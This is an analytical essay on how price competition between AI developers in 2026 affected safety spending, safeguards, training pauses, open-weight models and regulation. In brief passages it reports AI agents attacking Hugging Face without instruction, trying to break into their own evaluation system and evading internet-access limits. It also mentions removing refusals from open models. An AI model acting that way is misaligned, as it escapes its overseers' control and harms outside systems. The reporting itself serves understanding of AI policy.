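Developers rarely say what a safeguard costs, but Amodei did in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Users can trick any model into ignoring its training, so since mid-2025 Anthropic has also used classifiers that detect and block answers about biological weapons. Amodei wrote that these classifiers account for close to 5 per cent of the total cost of serving some models, and that they cut into Anthropic's margins.

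Anthropic's accounts show how much a developer could gain by removing classifiers. The table assumes that classifiers made up 5 per cent of the cost of serving paying customers, which is probably too high because the figure applies only to some models. The first row is hypothetical because Anthropic had not yet introduced the classifiers.

| Half-year | Revenue | Serving cost | Classifiers at 5% | Rise in gross profit without them |
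|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $1.02 billion | $51 million | 36% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $2.38 billion | $119 million | 0.9% |
| First half of 2026 at half the price, same volume | $8.14 billion | $2.38 billion | $119 million | 2.1% |

Anthropic would have gained little by removing its classifiers at its 2026 margins, even if prices had halved, but at its early 2025 margins, removing them would have raised its gross profit by more than a third. Removing classifiers could raise profit by 45 per cent for a host of open models that keeps 10 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs.

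Amodei worried that companies would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by acting selfishly but all do worse when everyone does. Any one developer saves money by dropping its classifiers, whatever the others do, while the public bears most of the added risk. He noted that some other companies, but not all, had also adopted classifiers, and that nothing required any of them to continue. He thought the problem might ultimately need government action.

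His argument is about what could happen, and he gave no example of a company that had removed its classifiers. The figures in the table also leave out sales lost when a safeguard annoys customers. Those lost sales mattered more for Fable 5.

### Customers who would not use Fable 5

Fable 5 came with new classifiers that let Anthropic pass requests touching on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation to the less capable Opus 4.8, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, but keeps prompts 30 days*. The distillation check also protected Anthropic's business by making it harder for competitors to train their models on Fable's answers.

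Anthropic also kept every prompt and answer for at least 30 days. It argued that it could catch some attackers, especially those using credentials stolen from customers, only by comparing activity across many requests and accounts. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the rule overrode existing contracts that barred data retention, and customers could not opt out.

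Anthropic's help page quoted the security chiefs of two customers, the data company Databricks and the payments company Stripe, in support of the rule, according to a copy in Hacker News' *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. But Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of the models, and banks, hospitals and law firms could not reconcile the rule with their duties of confidentiality. The software company Retool had promised in nearly all its contracts to delete customers' data, and its chief executive told the Wall Street Journal that it never used Fable because it could not have kept that promise.

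The rule reduced L, the term in the price formula for the extra value a buyer gets from the closed model. For Retool, the rule removed that value altogether, so no discount on Fable would have helped.

Anthropic changed the rule in September, when it launched Fable 5.1. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the company had talked to more than 100 business customers. Anthropic described the launch as a response to feedback "on price, data retention, and safeguards". Fable 5.1 also came with the 75 per cent cut in the price of cached input.

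Under the new system, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the data needed for monitoring stays in cloud storage that the customer controls. Customers can use their own encryption keys and decide who reviews suspicious activity. Anthropic claimed the system would protect privacy as fully as keeping no data would, and would still be among the best at preventing misuse.

The system was not ready in September, however, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without any data retention until it was. Anthropic's classifiers could still check these customers' individual requests, but the company gave up the longer record that it had called necessary in June. Restricting the exception to eligible customers may have limited the added risk if Anthropic chose only customers it trusted, but it had introduced the retention rule partly because of stolen credentials.

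This is the clearest case from 2026 of commercial pressure weakening a safeguard. Customers could choose other models, and a month earlier OpenAI had announced its own way of monitoring misuse without keeping data. Thin margins were not the cause, since Anthropic's gross margin was 85 per cent in the first half of the year. Competition can therefore loosen a safeguard even at a company with high gross margins, though it can also improve one if the new system does what Anthropic claims.

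### Pauses in training and a cancelled release

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, without being told to. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei wrote in a September essay that the agents had also tried to break into the system evaluating them. He added that Anthropic had had similar but less serious incidents, partly because it had not filtered out all of its faulty training environments.

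OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models practise tasks and get rewards for success. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of this training for its latest models. Less than three weeks earlier, it had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

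In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access. On 28 September, news emerged that it had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its top model due in October. The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times gave safety as the reason, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

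Six days earlier, OpenAI had started selling GPT-6 Sol at half the price of its predecessor, and it released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol within about a day of the news about Astra. OpenAI was therefore competing hard on price in one part of the market while withholding the product it could have charged the most for. It could keep selling the existing GPT-6 Astra, which reduced the cost of the decision.

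### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that it had postponed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect the weights against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Protecting the weights also protects Anthropic's income, because anyone who stole them could run or sell the model.

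On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei gave more detail in a second essay on slowing AI development. Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment as well as security. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

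Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees into safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and planned to move more than 100 others. After training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using the model for research into making later models more capable, though it could use the model for safety research during that time. The company was also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

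Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, the news agency AFP reported in an article carried by TechCentral.ie. That is more than $13 billion. A six-week delay would remove more than a third of a four-month lead if the rival's release date stayed the same.

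In the short run, however, the delay may have saved Anthropic money. Pretraining uses many chips for weeks or months, and Anthropic was renting extra chips at high short-term rates. If it used the idle chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments, it needed to rent fewer. The delay would cost Anthropic money later if a rival's model reached customers first.

*Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check the original date or the new one. This is a good objection, although the piece also pointed out that false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so there probably was some delay. Anthropic had also kept selling new products, releasing Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. These sales are weaker evidence against the delay, since it applied to a model that did not yet exist.

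Anthropic explained its release of Opus 5.5 by saying that its call for a slowdown was mainly about future models that could fully automate AI research. But it told prospective shareholders that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that took fewer, according to TechCentral.ie. It also said that safety work takes a lot of resources and has an unclear return.

### Taking chips from customers or from research

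Anthropic's delay slowed the development of more capable models, while classifiers use computing power that could serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the choice between taking computing power for safety from capability research and taking it from customers. (Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is not the Gan who studied the Texas thrifts.) In the model, a developer divides its chips between capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to reduce the chance of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers can lose and how late each advance can arrive.

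If the extra chips for safety are taken from serving customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates, but customers get less service now. If they are taken from capability research, safety researchers have more time before each advance, but customers wait longer for better models and the world is exposed for longer to the risks of each capability level. Which option is better for customers depends on how much they would gain once the period of rapid development ends. If that gain is above a certain threshold, customers lose less when the chips are taken from serving them. Below it, they also lose little when the chips are taken from capability research.

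Gan calculates that moving chips early from serving customers to safety research would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 51 per cent, or from 25 per cent to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. Cutting capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point in the best case Gan tested. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk, and nobody has measured that speed.

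A price war could make this option harder for a real developer, which would need those chips to make up for lower prices by selling more. Gan measures the lost service but not the developer's profits.

### What low-cost developers publish

The AI Safety Index covers several developers of cheap or open models. The table gives some of the grades from the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, where A is the best and F is a fail.

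| Developer | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

None of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or the French company Mistral had published a full safety framework for handling dangerous capabilities. The reviewers credited Z.ai with building some safety research into its products and preparing for incidents. They found Alibaba more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. They listed no progress for DeepSeek. They thought the three Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety work.

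The grades rely on public documents and a survey of the companies, so a developer that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing would get a low grade. They also don't cover Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 competes for some of the most profitable work.

Low prices and poor safety grades do not always go together. xAI failed overall, although it had charged more for Grok 4 than OpenAI did for o3. Meta came fourth, although it gives away many of its models. Having money does not seem to be enough to earn a good grade, since Alibaba could pay for safety research out of its other businesses but did worse than Anthropic, which depends on selling its models.

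Skipping safeguards also explains very little of the low prices. Removing classifiers that make up 5 per cent of serving cost would save a developer only that 5 per cent, while the long agent job that cost $23.50 on Fable 5 cost 9 cents on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Low-cost developers may save more by testing less before release, but at high volumes testing adds little to the cost per token.

### The missing figures for safety spending

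The best way to test the claim would be to compare each developer's safety spending before and after the price cuts, but no frontier developer regularly publishes figures for its safety budget, safety staff or the share of its computing used for safety. Anthropic's prospectus does not separate safety research from other research.

Anthropic estimated that about 6 per cent of its computing for AI research and development went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* gives a range of 6 to 12 per cent, but the higher number seems to come from a separate estimate for research done by AI.

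If Anthropic's spending that week was similar to its average for the first half of 2026, 6 per cent would be at least $14 million worth of computing. But one week's figure cannot show whether the share was rising or falling, and that week ended before OpenAI's price cuts began. Spending on safety can also rise while its share falls. If a company doubles its research computing and the safety share falls from 6 to 4 per cent, the amount of computing used for safety still rises by a third.

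The London firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3 per cent of the four companies' more than 11,000 staff, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but declined to give their own.

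Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic. If that count were right, the transfers Amodei described in November would more than double it, although some of those people were moving to security and other work. Anthropic said many employees reduce risks as part of other jobs. This is plausible, but it makes the company's safety effort hard to measure from outside.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that independent evaluators working inside the company's offices monitor how it allocates computing. That could eventually produce the missing series. However, according to Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the end of November neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving such evaluators the full employee access that both had promised. He attributed this partly to the companies' need to protect trade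 secrets.

### Other reasons for the pauses

The July attack on Hugging Face is the simplest explanation for the August pauses, because it came just before them and revealed the kind of problems that a pause in training could help fix. It explains Anthropic's later delay less well, because Amodei said that no safety or security incident had triggered that delay.

Political pressure grew in September. California's governor ordered state agencies to draft stronger safety recommendations, and two members of Congress proposed prison sentences of up to 20 years for developers who broke a ban on superintelligence. These steps came too late to cause the August pauses but may have influenced OpenAI's decisions later in September.

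The government did not always push for more caution. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a national security risk, and the dispute was still in court in the autumn (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Anthropic kept its restrictions even though it lost a large customer as a result.

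After Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a government order forced it to disable both models for all customers, according to a company statement quoted in JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*. Counting every day that a model was unavailable as safety effort would therefore give Anthropic too much credit.

The planned share sales gave developers reasons both to be careful and to hurry. A serious accident could have ruined Anthropic's offering, but investors also wanted new models and growing sales. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, thought some of the safety warnings might be marketing ahead of the listings. Marketing could explain public statements better than it could explain a delayed training run, which Anthropic disclosed before the sale as a business risk. OpenAI had less reason to market a listing. Altman said on 12 September that safety concerns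 made it an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two weeks later.

Competition for staff may also have encouraged caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He claims those companies then take more interest in these practices. This effect could occur even when prices are low, as long as developers can afford to compete for the same researchers. Mowshowitz suspects that some applicants mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

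2026 is a weak test of the claim mainly because revenue grew. Anthropic's sales and funds rose while prices fell, so the company did not have to choose between safety work and paying its bills. An analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar told AFP that total spending on AI could keep growing even after a 90 per cent price cut, as long as use kept growing at its current pace. If developers become richer while prices fall, an increase in safety work is compatible with the idea that safety depends on spare money.

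### What the order of events can show

The summer's price war can't have made Anthropic drop its pledge, because the company dropped it in February. It could have done so because it expected a price war, but Kaplan's explanation was about how fast competitors were moving. The events of August to November also show that developers can cut prices steeply and still delay profitable models, at least while they have plenty of money.

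They don't show that the price cuts had no effect. OpenAI and Anthropic might have paused for longer if they had faced less competition. Cuts to safety budgets could also take time to appear, because companies plan their hiring and computing months ahead. The developers most likely to be short of money also disclose the least.

A better comparison would be between two developers that faced the same incidents and political pressure, only one of which lost income to low-cost rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic are not such a pair. Both cut their prices and could still raise tens of billions of dollars, and OpenAI has not published the accounts that would show how the cuts affected its margins.

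## The 2026 dispute over whether cheap open models help or harm safety

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 started a public argument about how strong open models affect the companies that sell closed ones. K3 cost less per token than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Moonshot promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Some commentators thought such models would slow AI development by taking money from the leading companies, but they disagreed about whether that was bad.

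### Slower progress as a benefit

The day after the release, Dean Ball criticised open-weight models as "inherently decelerationist" in a post that onusoz (2026) shared. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, worked at OpenAI. He argued that open models deter spending on chips and data centres, and was surprised that "accelerationists", who want AI to advance quickly, were so keen on these models.

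Ball had explained in June why timing matters so much to a closed developer (quoted in Willison, 2026). A developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release. Competitors then catch up and margins shrink, so every week of delay is expensive.

Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models, agreed with Ball's reasoning but welcomed the result. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he argued that strong open models leave closed developers with less profit to put into their next models. He added that investors also expect lower earnings, so they provide less in later funding rounds. The most powerful AI would therefore arrive later, which Lambert thought would give people more time to deal with new capabilities and keep a few companies from gaining too much power.

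Lambert's argument reverses the usual worry about price competition. Lambert accepts that cheap models reduce margins and slack, but argues that slack also funds more capable models, so losing it could make AI safer by slowing their development. Bostrom made a similar argument about openness in 2017, before AI companies had much profit to lose.

### Would the leaders have less to invest?

In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) disputed Ball's claim that open models deter investment. Linux, a free operating system, does much of what Windows does, yet companies built Android and much of the cloud industry on it, and profits moved to other products. Stout also argued that free models are little threat if customers keep paying for the best models, and that if customers stop, the best models were not worth the extra price.

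That leaves out timing. Customers may value the best model highly but pay for it too briefly to cover the cost of training it. Linux is also a better precedent for the technology industry as a whole than for a company like Anthropic, whose main product is the model.

In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Ben Thompson thought closed developers could do well even if customers came to see models as interchangeable. He imagined three suppliers that can each make 10 units of the same product, at a cost of $10, $15 and $20 a unit. If customers want 25 units at $20, all three can sell at that price. The first makes a profit of $10 a unit, the second $5 and the third nothing.

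Thompson believed OpenAI and Anthropic were probably among the cheapest suppliers of frontier-quality answers. K3 had lower list prices than GPT-5.6 Sol ($3 versus $5 for input and $15 versus $30 for output), but it reportedly needed more tokens for the same work. Thompson attributed the leaders' high prices to a chip shortage, and expected that once they had more chips, they would make up for lower prices with higher sales.

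Nobody outside the companies can check that cost comparison. Anthropic's record share offering came four months after K3 appeared, so open models had not cut off its funding. Any slowdown from lower investment was probably small in 2026.

K3 may also have been less surprising than the reaction suggested. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who said the model was roughly where he would have expected from the existing trend. Investors who had followed that trend would already have allowed for a model like K3.

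### Where the last dollar goes

If lower profits do slow development, the effect on safety depends on what the developer cuts. Alder, the hypothetical company from the first section, spends $350 million a year on training and $50 million on safety. Suppose it needs to spend $700 million more on training to reach a dangerous new capability. At that rate, it will take 24 months and spend $100 million on safety along the way.

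Now suppose cheap open models cost Alder $40 million a year in profit, and it has to cut its spending by the same amount.

| Yearly cut | Training per year | Safety per year | Time to reach the capability | Safety spending by then | Safety spending after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $350 million | $50 million | 24 months | $100 million | $100 million |
| $40 million from training | $310 million | $50 million | 27.1 months | $113 million | $100 million |
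| $35 million from training, $5 million from safety | $315 million | $45 million | 26.7 months | $100 million | $90 million |
| $20 million from each | $330 million | $30 million | 25.5 months | $64 million | $60 million |
| $40 million from safety | $350 million | $10 million | 24 months | $20 million | $20 million |

In the third row, an eighth of the cut comes from safety, which is also safety's share of the original budget, so Alder does the same amount of safety work before it reaches the capability as it would have without the cut. It does more if safety's share of the cut is less than an eighth, and less if the share is more than an eighth. Even in the third row, governments and outside researchers gain almost three months to prepare.

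The last column shows what happens if a competitor reaches the capability in 24 months anyway. Alder then gains no time by progressing more slowly, and none of the cuts leaves it with more safety work done. Lambert's argument therefore works only if the whole frontier slows down. It may not, because Google can fund its models from advertising, and Lambert thinks Chinese developers need far less money than American ones to build a good model.

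There is little evidence about how much of each additional dollar AI companies spend on safety. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6 per cent of its research computing in one week of July, but this is an average and doesn't show what the company would cut first. OpenAI refused its Superalignment team's requests for extra chips while the company was growing, which suggests that little of each additional dollar went to that team.

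AI companies may also cut different things when profits fall than they fund when profits rise. Managers could spend new money on a larger training run, then protect that run in a bad year by cutting research that brings in no revenue. Falling profits would then harm safety even though rising profits would do little for it.

### Profit, power and warning time

High profits can pay for caution, but they also give a few companies power over everyone else. Lambert thought any single company would probably have trouble controlling such an important technology safely. The investor Gavin Baker objected on commercial grounds, saying in Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* that two or three dominant developers with 90 per cent margins would be bad for every other part of the industry.

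Scott Alexander, who has long written about the dangers of AI, took a neutral position in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He thought open models could keep people from depending on a few companies and their rules. He reported that most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral. He estimated that closed models were about six months ahead of open ones. If the developers of closed models learned to make them safe, those six months would give everyone time to prepare for unsafe open models.

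Lambert also wanted the best models to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appeared. This conflicts with his other hope, because as open models get closer to the frontier, they reduce closed developers' profits more but leave less warning time. That time was already shrinking for certain cybersecurity tasks. According to Zvi, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on these tasks even before K3, down from six to ten months a year earlier.

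### What people can do with the weights

Published weights let outside researchers examine a model and develop safeguards for it without asking its developer. This research doesn't depend on closed developers' margins, so it could continue through a price war.

Open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security team first turned to American closed models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish the team from an attacker. The team then used an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 traces left by the attack, according to a report quoted in Stratechery.

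Anyone can retrain an open model to remove its refusals, and its developer cannot withdraw the model once it is released. Zvi found no sign that K3 had any safeguards against misuse in biology.

Alexander was willing to accept some of this risk. He expected the first serious attacks to cause limited damage and push governments to restrict open models, and he thought a campaign to restrict them earlier would fail. He acknowledged that this plan might not work because bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that models could go from slightly to extremely useful to attackers before anyone tried to use them in an attack.

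### The open letter and Anthropic's answer

On 24 July, a group of 25 companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked the US government to avoid premature restrictions on open models, after reports that it was considering a ban on Chinese ones. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

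OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed later, and there were more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

The signatories argued that open models lower costs, give customers more control and help defenders keep up with attackers. They also argued that relying on a few closed models is dangerous, because those models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. They admitted that a developer loses control of its weights after releasing them. They did not discuss whether lower prices would leave closed developers with less money for safety.

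Amodei replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. In his view, forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American developers from competition but would not stop criminals. He supported three other measures:

- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
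- stopping distillation on an industrial scale
- requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter but doubted that open models necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions, and pointed to research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make open models safer.

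PPC Land reported that some critics had accused Anthropic of favouring a ban to protect its business. Before OpenAI and Google signed, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* had pointed out that all three closed developers stood to gain from a crackdown.

Amodei's opposition to a ban answers the simplest form of the accusation well, but two of his three measures would still help Anthropic keep its prices up. He argued that China could not build more powerful models than America without American chips, and that distillation helped Chinese developers stay within a few months of the frontier. If he is right, cutting off the chips and stopping distillation would make open models fall further behind, and Anthropic could charge a premium for longer. Mandatory testing is more neutral, because Anthropic would have to pay for it too.

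The supporters of open models also had commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, which both signed, earn money by serving open ones. Lambert's Interconnects signed too. Zvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argued that many signatories wanted models to become cheap because they sell products that customers use alongside models. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides had kept the debate shallow. Since nearly everyone involved had something to gain, the accusation about motives is little help in deciding which policies would make AI safer.

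It is also unclear how much a crackdown on distillation would achieve. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, claimed that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Anthropic had previously accused three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But Ball and Lambert doubted that distillation explained most of K3's performance. If they are right, stopping distillation would not restore much of the closed developers' lead.

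### Which rules reach low-cost developers

A safety rule that covers only expensive closed models gives cheap competitors a further cost advantage. Some of the American bills proposed that summer would have had this effect.

The FRONTIER Act would write into federal law much of the approach in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, including published safety frameworks and incident reports. According to Zvi, its full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. Such thresholds spare small firms costs they may not be able to afford, but they also favour companies with low prices.

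Suppose a law applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer charging $5 per million tokens would reach the threshold after selling 100 trillion tokens, while one charging 50 cents would have to sell 1,000 trillion. A developer that published its weights and let others host the model might never reach it, however widely used or dangerous the model was. Amodei's testing proposal avoids this problem by basing its threshold on a model's capability.

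Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to be able to shut down their models in an emergency. It would cover only hosted models, because nobody can switch off copies that people have already downloaded. Zvi also pointed out that coverage would depend on a model's past revenue, so a new model would not be covered on its first day.

The White House had a 30-day review for new models, but Moonshot did not submit K3. "I guess the program really is voluntary", Ball said. Zvi expected Moonshot to ignore the frontier AI rules in California and the European Union too, and expected both authorities to allow it. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some documentation duties, unless it classes them as posing a systemic risk. This exemption may matter less to a developer like Moonshot than whether the rules are enforced.

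Amodei accepted that mandatory testing would have to be global to work, which would require the Chinese government's cooperation. He thought China might agree to limited measures against biological weapons, since it would also be at risk.

Restrictions on Chinese models would be hard to enforce. In September Mozilla reported that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. Stout explained that putting a company on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist, limits what others can export to it but doesn't stop Americans from downloading its models. A ban under emergency economic powers could also fail in court, because the law that grants those powers exempts informational materials.

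The government had also considered making American companies guarantee the security of any Chinese models they host and accept liability for breaches, according to an Axios report quoted in Interconnects. Such a rule would affect many ordinary buyers, because they get open models through hosts. It would also raise the hosts' costs (c0 in the price formula), so closed developers could charge more. But it would not affect an attacker who ran the weights on private machines. The law firm Mishcon de Reya was similarly concerned that limiting access to open models could favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

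Stout preferred requiring closed developers to protect their own APIs. These developers can see fake accounts and suspicious requests long before a regulator can, so they are well placed to stop distillation. This approach would not restrict open models, but closed developers would have to pay for the extra security.

### Paying for safety without relying on profits

Public funding could protect safety research and testing from a price war. The letter's signatories asked for more computing power for researchers and start-ups, and for investment in shared evaluation tools. Lambert wanted the government to build up its ability to test models quickly, as Operation Warp Speed had done for COVID-19 vaccines.

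Public testers could examine an open model without its developer's permission. This would help with companies like Moonshot that don't take part in voluntary reviews. But unless the developer shares the weights in advance, testers can study the model only after release, when it is too late to keep a dangerous model off the market.

Public money can also make models more capable. Ball said that when he worked in government, start-ups lobbied him for a federally funded data centre, costing at least $10 billion, where they could train models at subsidised rates and then give them away. A programme meant to support safety would therefore need to reserve money for safety.

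Developers could also set money aside while they are doing well. Anthropic plans to put an initial 5 per cent of its equity into a Public Benefit Fund (Patience 2026, *Edition 15*). At the company's $1.5 trillion valuation, that would be worth about $75 billion. If the fund paid for independent safety research, a bad year at Anthropic would not immediately reduce the research budget. But the fund's shares would lose value if investors came to expect lower profits, so cheap competitors could still reduce the money available to it.

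### Agreements between developers

On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. If all developers slowed, none would lose customers to the others by being careful.

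Antitrust law bars American AI companies from fixing prices with their competitors, even if they plan to spend the extra money on safety. An agreement to delay new models would also be legally risky, because it would limit what customers could buy. Agreements to share testing methods would carry less legal risk, but would not remove the pressure to release quickly. A government-ordered pause would carry less antitrust risk for the companies than one they arranged themselves.

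An agreement that left out the developers of cheap open models would also give them a chance to catch up. Those that rely on distillation might slow down too, though, because they would have no new models to copy. Including Moonshot and DeepSeek would require support from the Chinese government. In the week of K3's release, President Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI.
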